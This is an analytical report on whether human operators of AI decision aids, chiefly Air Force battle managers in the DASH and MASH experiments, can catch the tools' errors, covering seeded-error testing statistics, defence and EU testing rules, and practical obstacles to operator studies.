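Better average accuracy can hide harm to particular patients. Suppose one patient in ten received advice as biased as that used by Jabbour and colleagues, and the other nine received ordinary advice with explanations. If the measured effects carried over, average accuracy would still rise by about 2.8 points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 11.3). There would be a net gain as long as fewer than about 28 per cent of patients received biased advice. A hospital that looked only at the average would therefore approve the system even though doctors made less accurate decisions about the patients who received biased advice.

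One of the sleep scorers, when given unexplained suggestions from the start, looked only at the moments the AI had flagged and accepted nearly all the suggestions. They finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18, and their total count was the most accurate of the eight by the AI's training standard. But the AI had missed 41 of the 233 arousals in that standard over the whole night, and a scorer who looks only at flagged moments can't find those. When the same scorer used the AI to check two other recordings, they ended up with 236 false marks by the consensus standard, yet they said the AI was right 95 per cent of the time.

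The problem grows as errors become rarer. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1 case in 100, and operators who see only its output catch 60 per cent of the errors and accept 90 per cent of the correct outputs. With an explanation, they catch only 30 per cent of the errors but accept 92 per cent of the correct outputs. Overall accuracy rises by about 1.7 points, even though operators catch half as many errors. The exchange is worthwhile only if missing an error does less than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, and the harm could easily be greater than that when a battle manager is deciding whether to fire.

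Even if the explanation had no effect on decisions when the system was right, a trial of overall performance would probably not detect the damage, because accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. With accuracy near 90 per cent, researchers would need about 157,000 independent decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. If they deliberately inserted errors and scored those separately, about 40 independent chances to catch an error in each group would be enough.

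London and Kendall could accept this argument and still say that only performance matters, since catching a seeded error is a kind of performance. The remaining dispute is whether operators also need to know how the system can fail. A test with seeded errors covers only the failures that researchers thought to include. A battle manager who knows that a tool relies heavily on transponder replies might doubt a "hostile" label in a situation that no test had covered. Researchers could test whether such knowledge helps by teaching half of a group of operators about a system's weaknesses, checking what they learnt, and comparing how many unfamiliar errors each half catches.

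## What official rules require and what military trials have measured

An AI tool that advises battle managers could enter service without anyone checking whether the managers can tell when its advice is wrong. This depends partly on official rules. Some require an understandable design, while others require testers to find out what users understand, which comes close to requiring an operator study.

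### Duties to design and duties to test

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires the interface of such a weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators". A developer wouldn't meet this requirement by showing that other engineers can follow the screen. The directive also calls for realistic testing of the weapon as a whole, but it doesn't define "readily understandable" or specify what operators would have to do to show that they understand the interface.

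The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, including missile defence. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, both in normal conditions and when the system is operating outside the range in which it should perform as expected. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent bad outcomes. These requirements correspond closely to forward simulation and error detection. If the manual had applied when the Army was testing Patriot, testers would have had to examine whether crews could cope with misclassified aircraft.

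The manual requires an evaluation but sets no pass mark, minimum number of users or share of errors that users must catch. It includes a general requirement for scientific rigour, but testers might still try to satisfy it with a questionnaire about how predictable the system felt. Schuff and colleagues found that such ratings could stay the same while people's predictions got worse. Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system, although the Patriot crews had too much confidence in their system.

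The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The department intends to update it when test procedures for these mature. Until then, the manual's requirements don't cover a planning tool built on a language model, although such a tool may be especially hard to check because it can write a fluent justification for a bad plan. The manual also covers only systems that the department acquires, so it probably doesn't cover an early prototype in an experiment. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks cover developmental testing, the engineering trials that usually come earlier, but they are only advisory.

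British defence policy sets a similar goal to the American directive. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements a set of ethical principles, one of which is understanding. Under this principle, relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must include ways to make this possible. A project team still has to decide what "appropriately" means for a particular operator and how to test it.

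Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act also mainly set requirements for design. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. They must also enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 9 requires providers to test whether systems meet such requirements, but it doesn't prescribe an experiment with users. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

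Even then, the act would not help every operator, because it exempts systems built only for military purposes and excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. It is more likely to cover a tool that advises intensive-care doctors, because such a tool could count as a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices comes closest to describing an operator study. It recommends that manufacturers test the final design with at least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users, so a company's engineers couldn't stand in for nurses. Participants work under realistic conditions on the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance is not binding, and a test with 15 people can miss a serious problem. If one nurse in ten would misread a warning, there is about a 21 per cent chance that none of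 the 15 does. Even if all 15 read it correctly, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18 per cent.

### The DASH and MASH experiments

The US Air Force has had battle managers try new AI tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team build tools with advice from the people who would use them. The three DASH events of 2025 each covered one step in planning an operation. In May 2026, a larger event called MASH (M for "multi") combined the three steps, and another DASH followed in July.

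| Event | Decision the tools supported | Published result on speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Which actions are possible and allowed against a target | Decisions seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon or other system to use | Recommendations 16 times faster | Machine errors similar to human errors |
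| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to combine everything into a plan | Up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's estimate | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions against targets, and plans | No figure | No figure |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with new software built by four companies and a military team. Machines answered more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the battle managers always used the new tools second, practice probably explains some of the gain, though it is unlikely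 to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs service, reports "anecdotal" evidence that the tools helped operators process information and feel more confident. The tools needed little training, which is evidence that they were easy to use, but not that operators understood them.

### More options than anyone can check

In DASH 2, battle managers had to match targets with the aircraft, weapons and other resources best suited to attack them. In *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, reports that final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The evaluators measured speed, quantity and quality.

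Accounts differ greatly on how much time the tools saved. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that machines made recommendations 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the same team, says that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that an algorithm generated a plan in 10 seconds and a person took 16 minutes, which makes the algorithm 96 times faster. None of these figures clearly includes the time an operator needs to check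 a recommendation.

That time could be considerable. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to review the options for one problem. She would have to rely on the software's ranking and look at the first few. The most dangerous error would then be a bad option at the top of the list, and she could infer little from the overall error rate about how often that happened.

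Some recommendations in DASH 2 were wrong. Ohlund said about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 per cent. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. An operator would need to know both the sensor and the forecast to notice such a mistake, and the rest of the plan might look reasonable.

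Battle managers may also have trouble checking the suggestions they were least likely to think of themselves. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might be better. He valued the tools because they could suggest options he wouldn't have thought of, but he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would probably find it harder to recognise that a tool had recommended the wrong satellite than the wrong aircraft.

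The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that these reasons made battle managers more confident in their decisions. This is weak evidence that the reasons helped, since explanations also made the fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions.

### Whether the AI's plans were better

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce complete plans for problems such as moving aircraft to another base or protecting a disabled ship. According to an official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool reached 97 per cent, and the tools were up to 90 per cent faster.

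Seven software teams took part, and the 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes people's plans in general. The best of seven scores will usually include some luck. If all seven tools produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time and evaluators marked 30 plans from each, the highest score would average close to 90 per cent. Luck could not plausibly explain the whole gap, but it would be fairer to compare the average score of all the tools with the 48 per cent.

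The conditions also suited the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that the Air Force deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems and only an hour to solve them. Most operators had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The people often forgot or misremembered the details, while the company with the best tool had reorganised all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and making such a plan is one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

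Unfamiliar problems and time pressure are realistic, so the result still matters. A tool that can process a long briefing when exhausted people can't may also be useful in a war. But crews working on familiar problems with their usual equipment might have produced viable plans much more than 48 per cent of the time.

Who judged the plans also matters. Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, but neither its report nor the official account identifies the judges, explains how they defined "viable" or says whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge who knows that a computer wrote a plan may look harder for mistakes, or may assume its arithmetic is right. Judges may also disagree about whether a risky plan is viable, so a sound evaluation would have several judges mark the same plans independently and would publish how often they agreed.

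Weather, a likely source of errors, was largely missing from DASH 3. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The sensor mistake that Claude described in DASH 2 depended on the weather, so the tools may have had fewer chances to repeat it in DASH 3. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but a plan can be unworkable without containing such obvious errors.

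### Errors that remain after the operator has checked

Even if the 97 per cent figure were perfectly fair, it would describe the software's plans rather than the decisions people made with them. The same is true of the error rates that officials gave for DASH 1 and DASH 2. The published figures don't show whether operators caught most of a tool's mistakes, or approved them all and also rejected some of its good plans.

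First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first. In the DVIDS account, she said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", which she treated as starting points. She evidently didn't accept everything she saw, but she also said the experience had increased her trust in the system. Her account can't show whether she would have noticed a plan that looked complete but failed because of one wrong assumption.

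Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory who worked on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". To test that prediction, evaluators would have to compare people alone, the software alone and the two together on the same problems. The prediction may not hold for tools like the best one in DASH 3, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance on average. Operators who can write a viable plan only half the time may also have difficulty recognising one, though judging a plan is usually easier than writing it.

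MASH gave operators a more active part in finding faults. In May 2026, six companies and a military team built tools for airmen and members of the Space Force. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes operators serving as "expert evaluators", who probed the AI's decision logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but even a high rate of error detection among these participants would not tell us what ordinary crews could do. An operator who has spent two weeks looking for a tool's weaknesses will know them better than a colleague who receives the tool a year later.

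Linking the tools also creates a new difficulty for operators. In MASH, the first tool recommended actions against a target, the second chose the means and the third built a plan around them. Each tool could come from a different company. If each step were right 90 per cent of the time and mistakes were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. Operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. That makes the system easier to use, but it may hide which tool made a mistake and keep operators from learning that one is less reliable than the others.

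The results published so far concern speed and quantity. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, estimated that his team could complete five or six tasks with the tools in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from the team's week of practice. If the team approved the tools' mistakes along with their good recommendations, it would also have made more bad decisions in the same time.

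Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate plans. A member of the Space Force led the crew. Software showed developers and operators how each trial was going in real time. Frost said in the article that a well-designed team of people and machines could free up operators' "cognitive resources". That is encouraging for workload, but an operator can also save effort by checking less.

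None of these public accounts gives the share of wrong recommendations that operators caught, or mentions that organisers planted any. The Department of War states that the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform in military jobs, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, and it also analysed the July 2026 event. If the wing's records include each recommendation and the operator's response, experts could later judge which recommendations were wrong, and researchers could count how many of those the operators accepted.

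Future events could measure this directly. Organisers already have real operators, a demanding scenario and a collection of earlier tools' mistakes. They could place some of those mistakes near the top of the ranked lists and record which ones crews approve. They should test battle managers who did not help build the tools.

### Earlier military trials

*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, republished in 2016, describes an experiment from two decades before DASH that used a better-documented way of judging plans. The experiment tested CADET, a program that turned an outline for an Army brigade's attack into a detailed schedule. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios taken from Army exercises. The researchers gave the computer's plans the same visual style as those of human staff, so that appearance alone would not reveal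 the author.

The officers who judged the plans gave CADET's and the staff's about the same grades. CADET's plans usually took about 20 minutes to produce, while the staff's took around 16 person-hours. These grades are stronger evidence about the quality of plans than a percentage from unidentified judges. But the officers graded finished plans, some of which might have failed in battle, and the experiment didn't test whether a staff officer using CADET would spot its mistakes.

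A second experiment had such officers use CADET. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports that eight majors and lieutenant colonels planned with a set of aids that included CADET, while another eight planned by hand. The researchers tested whether the software would make officers follow a formula and found no evidence that it did. But each condition had only one team, so a difference between the teams could have hidden an effect of the software or created the appearance of one.

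DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called RAID that tested predictions of what an enemy would do next. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes experiments in which a commander fought simulated urban battles against a human team, sometimes with RAID's predictions and recommendations and sometimes with a staff of four human experts. The opposing team could not tell which kind of help he had, so they couldn't change their tactics to exploit it.

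This was a demanding comparison, because a commander at that level would not normally have such a staff during a battle. It resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal to compare an AI's explanation with one from a human expert. The commander could also ask for new predictions or change his plan at any time, as in a real battle. Winning more often with RAID would show that its predictions were useful, but it would not show that he knew when to distrust them.

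DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, set out to measure understanding. Its evaluation plan covered people's mental models (their ideas of how a system works and what it will do next), trust, satisfaction and performance. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, and that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, which is when an operator most needs them. But most participants worked without supervision, for example as paid online workers, so studies with people who do the job would need to confirm the result.

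The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues recorded how often cadets followed wrong advice, but it used a survey rather than a simulated battle with several tasks arriving at once. DASH uses experienced operators and a realistic workload, but there is no published count of the errors they catch.

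## Why operator studies are hard to run for military and other high-stakes tools

The Air Force already has battle managers try new AI tools at its DASH events, and Manual 5000.101 already directs testers to find out whether users can recognise a system's unexpected behaviour. But the public results don't include the share of a tool's errors that operators caught, partly for practical reasons. Most of the practical obstacles have a remedy, but the remedies take up operators' time, cost money or make the test less realistic, and some make another obstacle worse.

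### Too few operators

Suppose an air force releases 12 battle managers for a study. Each gets one seeded error, a friendly aircraft that the tool labels hostile, and all 12 catch it. Even so, 12 trials are too few to rule out a high miss rate.

Let p be the true miss rate, the share of all such battle managers who would miss this error. If the 12 decide independently, the chance that every one of them catches it is (1 − p)¹². With a miss rate of 5 per cent, that chance is 54 per cent, so a perfect score would be no surprise. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only one time in 20:

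(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 1 − 0.779 = 0.221

The study therefore can't rule out a miss rate as high as 22 per cent. If one of the 12 had missed the error, that upper bound would be 34 per cent. Twenty-nine battle managers would all have to catch the error to lower it to 10 per cent. A bound of 5 per cent would require 59, and a bound of 1 per cent would require 299, which may be more than an air force can spare.

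Researchers can show each person more errors. If 12 battle managers each caught all five errors they were shown, the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to about 5 per cent if every decision were independent. The bound would actually be higher, because decisions by the same person resemble one another. The extra errors would also make people more watchful.

A better remedy is to run the tests at events that operators already attend. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Pentagon's general instruction on such tests, tells test agencies to use training and joint exercises as much as possible. It also recommends statistical methods that update an estimate as each event adds data. Four exercises with 15 battle managers each would give 60 independent chances to catch an error, and nobody would have to leave their unit for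 a separate study. But a commander runs an exercise to train people and may not want false tracks in it. Combining the four results also makes sense only if the tool stays the same throughout.

### Consent in a chain of command

In the United States, research with human participants normally needs approval from an ethics committee, which checks the risks, the consent procedure and any payment. When the Department of Defense funds research at a university or company, its own officials also review the study against the department's rules before work starts. Siu and colleagues needed approval from both MIT's committee and the department's Human Research Protection Office for their follow-up experiment on robot rules, although the riskiest task was drawing routes on a map. The second review takes time, and changing the study can require another round.

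The department's extra rules matter most when the participants are service members. A sergeant may take a captain's request for volunteers as an order. Pentagon Instruction 3216.02 (2020), which governs research with people, forbids superiors to influence a subordinate's decision to take part. Superiors must also be absent when researchers recruit their subordinates and ask for consent. If the study carries more than minimal risk and researchers recruit people in a group, an independent ombudsperson must attend.

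These rules protect volunteers but make recruitment slower and the sample less representative. Commanders still have to release people from duty, so they often know who took part. Volunteers may also be unusually interested in AI, while people who distrust the tool or are too busy to try it don't sign up.

Rules also restrict payment. Participants in the follow-up experiment earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer, up to $35. Service members on duty generally can't accept money for taking part in research, apart from small sums for giving blood. Off duty, they can accept a reasonable payment, but it can't come directly from federal funds. Researchers who study operators during working hours therefore generally can't use bonuses to reward careful answers. They can offer feedback on performance instead, which many professionals may value more than a bonus of up to $20, but feedback during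 the study changes what participants do next.

An official operational test can avoid some of this. Commanders can assign crews to it as part of their job, which makes it easier to get a complete crew rather than a few enthusiastic volunteers. The test also may not count as research on human participants if its only purpose is to assess the equipment. But people who can't refuse to take part have a reason to hide their confusion if their superiors will see their scores. An independent team can withhold individual scores and report only group results, although a commander who sent 12 people may still guess who did badly.

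### Secrecy

Recordings of real radar tracks can reveal the radar's range and which objects it misidentifies, so the most realistic test material is often classified. Everyone who handles it needs a security clearance, and the test has to take place in a secure room. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis and may not learn that the study took place.

Researchers can build an unclassified version of the study with invented tracks and a simplified tool. Universities could then run it, and other scientists could check the results. But the invented tracks may lack whatever makes the real tool fail. A military team could test a few of the same designs in both versions to see whether the same design does best in each, but this would use up more operators.

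Secrecy about particular errors is reasonable. If an enemy learnt that crews accept a false "friendly" label whenever a certain signal is present, it could try to imitate the signal. The number of operators and seeded errors, and the share of those errors the operators caught, reveal much less. An air force could publish those figures and let reviewers with clearances examine the rest, although the defence department usually decides who gets a clearance.

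The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees these trials, must by law give Congress an unclassified version of an annual report. On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, restricted public access to 25 years of these reports. Readers now need a military identity card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

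The concern about combining facts is plausible, but it applies better to future reports than to old ones. Anyone could have copied the old reports during the years they were online, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted an archive of them that includes the office's lists of programmes (POGO, 2026). If a future report said that crews had missed a tool's errors, outsiders might never see it. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes a budget analyst who says Congress will also have less information when deciding how to buy weapons.

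### Danger that nobody can stage

Nobody can risk launching a real missile at a friendly aircraft to test whether a battle manager would stop the launch, so military planners use three forms of simulation, which differ in whether the people and the equipment are real.

| Simulation | People | Equipment | What it reproduces for a battle manager | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Real | Real | Radio traffic, weather, faulty equipment, fatigue | Enemy fire, dangerous errors, exact repetition |
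| Virtual | Real | Simulated | Decisions, deadlines and errors that researchers can repeat | Fear, real consequences, faults nobody modelled |
| Constructive | Simulated | Simulated | Large battles and their likely outcomes | The operator |

A constructive simulation can't measure operators' understanding by itself because it has no human operators, and having a language model play the battle manager would not change that. But software can simulate many aircraft while real battle managers work at simulated consoles, and a few real aircraft can join through a data link. Such combinations are probably the best available setting for studying dangerous errors.

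The simulations used in these studies are expensive to build. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to give developers and testers a common set of validated simulation tools. Its report *Safe and Effective* (2025) says this would avoid duplicated work. It would also let researchers compare tools from different companies on the same simulated traffic. However, if the shared model of enemy aircraft were wrong, the test results for every tool would be misleading.

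Operators can behave differently in a simulator than at work. Researchers who compare driving simulators with real roads distinguish absolute validity, where drivers behave the same in both, from relative validity, where a change such as a narrower lane has a similar effect in both. They find relative validity more often. By analogy, a simulator might correctly show that one explanation helps battle managers catch more errors than another, even if with either explanation they would catch fewer errors in combat than in the simulator.

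Whether operators expect a problem also affects how they respond to it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, put airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies such as an engine failure. Pilots responded consistently when the emergency came in the form they knew from training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. A battle manager who knows that today's session is about AI errors is closer to the position of a pilot facing the familiar emergency.

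Real decisions to fire are so rare that almost nobody can check whether a simulator reproduces them accurately. Researchers can plant an error in a long session that participants believe is ordinary training, then explain it afterwards. But the ethics committee has to approve that deception, and crews may distrust later exercises.

Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. This measures how well screeners spot weapons during actual work, at little extra cost. Inserting false hostile tracks could similarly test whether air defence operators catch errors, but during live operations a false track could lead to a real launch, so the method is suitable only when the launchers can't fire.

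### Software that changes before the study ends

A study might take six months to plan, approve, run and analyse. If the developer updates the tool every month, the results will describe a version that nobody uses any more. Freezing the software solves this but keeps crews on a version with known faults.

An update can harm operators even if it makes the tool more accurate. Over time, they learn where the old version fails, and the new version may fail somewhere else. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed in experiments with online workers that an update which made the AI more accurate could make people and AI perform worse together. They proposed a compatibility score:

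compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose developers run both versions of a track-labelling tool on 1,000 recorded tracks. The old version labels 950 correctly, the new one labels 970 correctly, and 930 tracks are labelled correctly by both. The compatibility score is 930 ÷ 950, or 98 per cent. Despite this high score, 20 of the new version's 30 errors are on tracks that the old version labelled correctly, so battle managers have had no chance to learn about two-thirds of the errors they now face.

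Developers can make this comparison overnight without any operators, and the results can help decide who needs to test the update. If the tool makes no new errors and the screen looks the same, a replay of old cases may be enough. If the tool makes new kinds of error, a few operators should try to catch them. A full study makes sense when an update changes what a label means, how the tool explains itself, how much time operators have, or the missions they use it for. It also makes sense when many small updates have together changed the tool substantially, which nobody will notice unless developers compare each version with the last one that operators tested.

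The Pentagon's instruction asks testers to review earlier data that later software changes may have affected. American rules for medical devices are more specific. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will check each one. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. An air force could ask for a similar plan with thresholds for retesting, so that nobody has to decide under deadline pressure whether an update is important enough to retest. The plan would not cover unexpected changes, and the company would still do much of the checking.

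Monitoring can find problems that the tests missed. The tool can record its output, the operator's decision and any later evidence about what the object was. But these records can be ambiguous. If crews reject fewer labels each month, the tool may have improved, or the crews may have stopped checking. Without later evidence, an error the crew missed looks the same as a correct label they accepted. Crews may also resent a record of every hesitation, so the air force would have to decide in advance whether commanders can use it to discipline them.

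### Operators who helped to build the tool

CNAS recommends that the military place operators alongside developers early, because design changes cost more later, and that developers consider explainability for operators from the start. This is sensible advice, and the MASH event followed a similar approach, but testing a tool on operators who helped build it can't show what ordinary crews would understand.

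The remedy is to keep some operators away from the tool until the final test. If an air force can spare 24 battle managers, it might use 12 to improve the design and reserve 12 for the test. This makes the test less certain. If all 12 reserved operators catch the seeded error, the upper bound on the miss rate is 22 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if all 24 had been reserved and had caught it.

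Researchers should choose the operators they reserve for the final test at random or from another unit. If the best battle managers go to the developers because they give the best advice, the reserve group will be weaker than the force as a whole. If the best are kept for the final test, the tool will look better than it would with typical operators. Someone who has taken part in one test can help with another, but not as a fresh participant, even if the researchers use new errors.

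Involving operators early also helps with measurement. CNAS asks programme offices to work with testers and operators to revise their performance measures as the design changes, since technical scores may not reflect how well a tool performs in operations. Battle managers could tell the company that a five-second delay makes a correct warning useless. Someone who did not build the tool should still set the pass mark for the final test.

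### Who pays for the test and who controls it

Under the Pentagon's instruction, the armed services plan, fund and carry out operational tests of their own systems, and the tests must include trained operators. The service that wants a tool therefore pays for the test that might delay it. Each service's test agency is separate from the offices that buy equipment, but both answer to the same leaders.

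The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides a check from outside the services. Congress created the office in 1983. The office chooses which programmes to oversee, reviews their tests and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* (Bertrand, 2025) cites officials who said the office cannot legally stop a programme if it finds problems. Its influence depends on its staff's expertise and on people reading its reports.

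In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his memo, in which he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. One defence official told Bertrand they believed the administration was worried about independent oversight of the Golden Dome missile defence system. The Pentagon denied any connection.

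Accounts differ on how many staff the office had before the cut, though all describe the cut as deep. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025,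 partly because the department had cancelled or merged some of them.

Staff also told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented problems. Staff have an obvious interest in saying so, and GAO did not report any weapon that had failed for this reason. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But a second opinion would be valuable for an operator study, because a service can meet the requirement with a questionnaire unless someone with the expertise to object is watching.

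The office has since recovered a little. GAO lists 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. Congress also amended the U.S. Code to require the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But as of May 2026, the office's report on the effects of the cuts was overdue under a deadline set by Congress, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the public reports.

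New AI tools may be especially likely to escape oversight if they use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and equipment that the military wants soon. Only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026, according to a GAO finding cited in the lawmakers' letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require some oversight of them. It also asked whether the department needs its own store of test data. The House's defence bill for 2027 has sections on the office's deputy directors and on a test repository, according to the contents list on Bill Sponsor. However, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the prospects for a final act uncertain.

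Good operator studies need more than extra staff. CNAS recommends turning broad principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can use, and sharing examples of how to test them. One such measure would set a minimum share of seeded errors that operators must catch and a maximum share of correct outputs they may reject. CNAS also wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers can't plan to test an operator's understanding of a component they don't know about.

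### Hospitals and air traffic control

Several of these problems are less severe in hospitals. There are far more doctors than battle managers, and patient records supply thousands of real cases, many with a known outcome. Hospitals can also run a tool in silent mode, where it analyses current patients but doctors don't see its output. Its mistakes then don't put anyone's treatment at risk, and researchers can use them as seeded errors in a later study. Researchers still have to protect patients' privacy, and a trainee may find it hard to refuse when a senior doctor asks for volunteers.

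Air traffic control is a closer comparison to air defence. Controllers watch tracks on a screen, have little time and rarely see a serious error, but one such error can kill hundreds of people. They already train in simulators, so researchers can test them on familiar equipment with realistic traffic without endangering aircraft. Much civil traffic data is also easier to share than military radar recordings.

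Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a tool that warned when aircraft might come too close to each other. The participants were experienced, fully qualified controllers working in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and controllers would have less information about where aircraft were going.

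In the first experiment, the tool was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the tool was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict manually than with the tool.

A study with only reliable advice would have supported using the tool and missed this drawback. The experiment did not test whether an explanation would have helped, and one conflict can't represent every way such a tool might fail. But it shows that researchers can recruit qualified operators for a dangerous job, give them a faulty aid in a simulator and measure what they miss.

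Air defence would still be harder to test, because its operators face an enemy who studies their tools and tries to cause errors, which doctors and civil controllers normally don't. An air force that copied the experiment with controllers would need people to play that enemy and would have to repeat the test as tactics changed.

### When delay costs lives

In his memo, Hegseth complained of functions that did not help the military deploy the best systems rapidly. The objection behind this complaint is serious, because if a tool would save soldiers or patients now, people may die while researchers recruit participants and wait for approvals. An enemy may also field a similar tool first. Testing a tool first can do more harm than deploying it early, and requiring certainty would keep useful tools out of service indefinitely.

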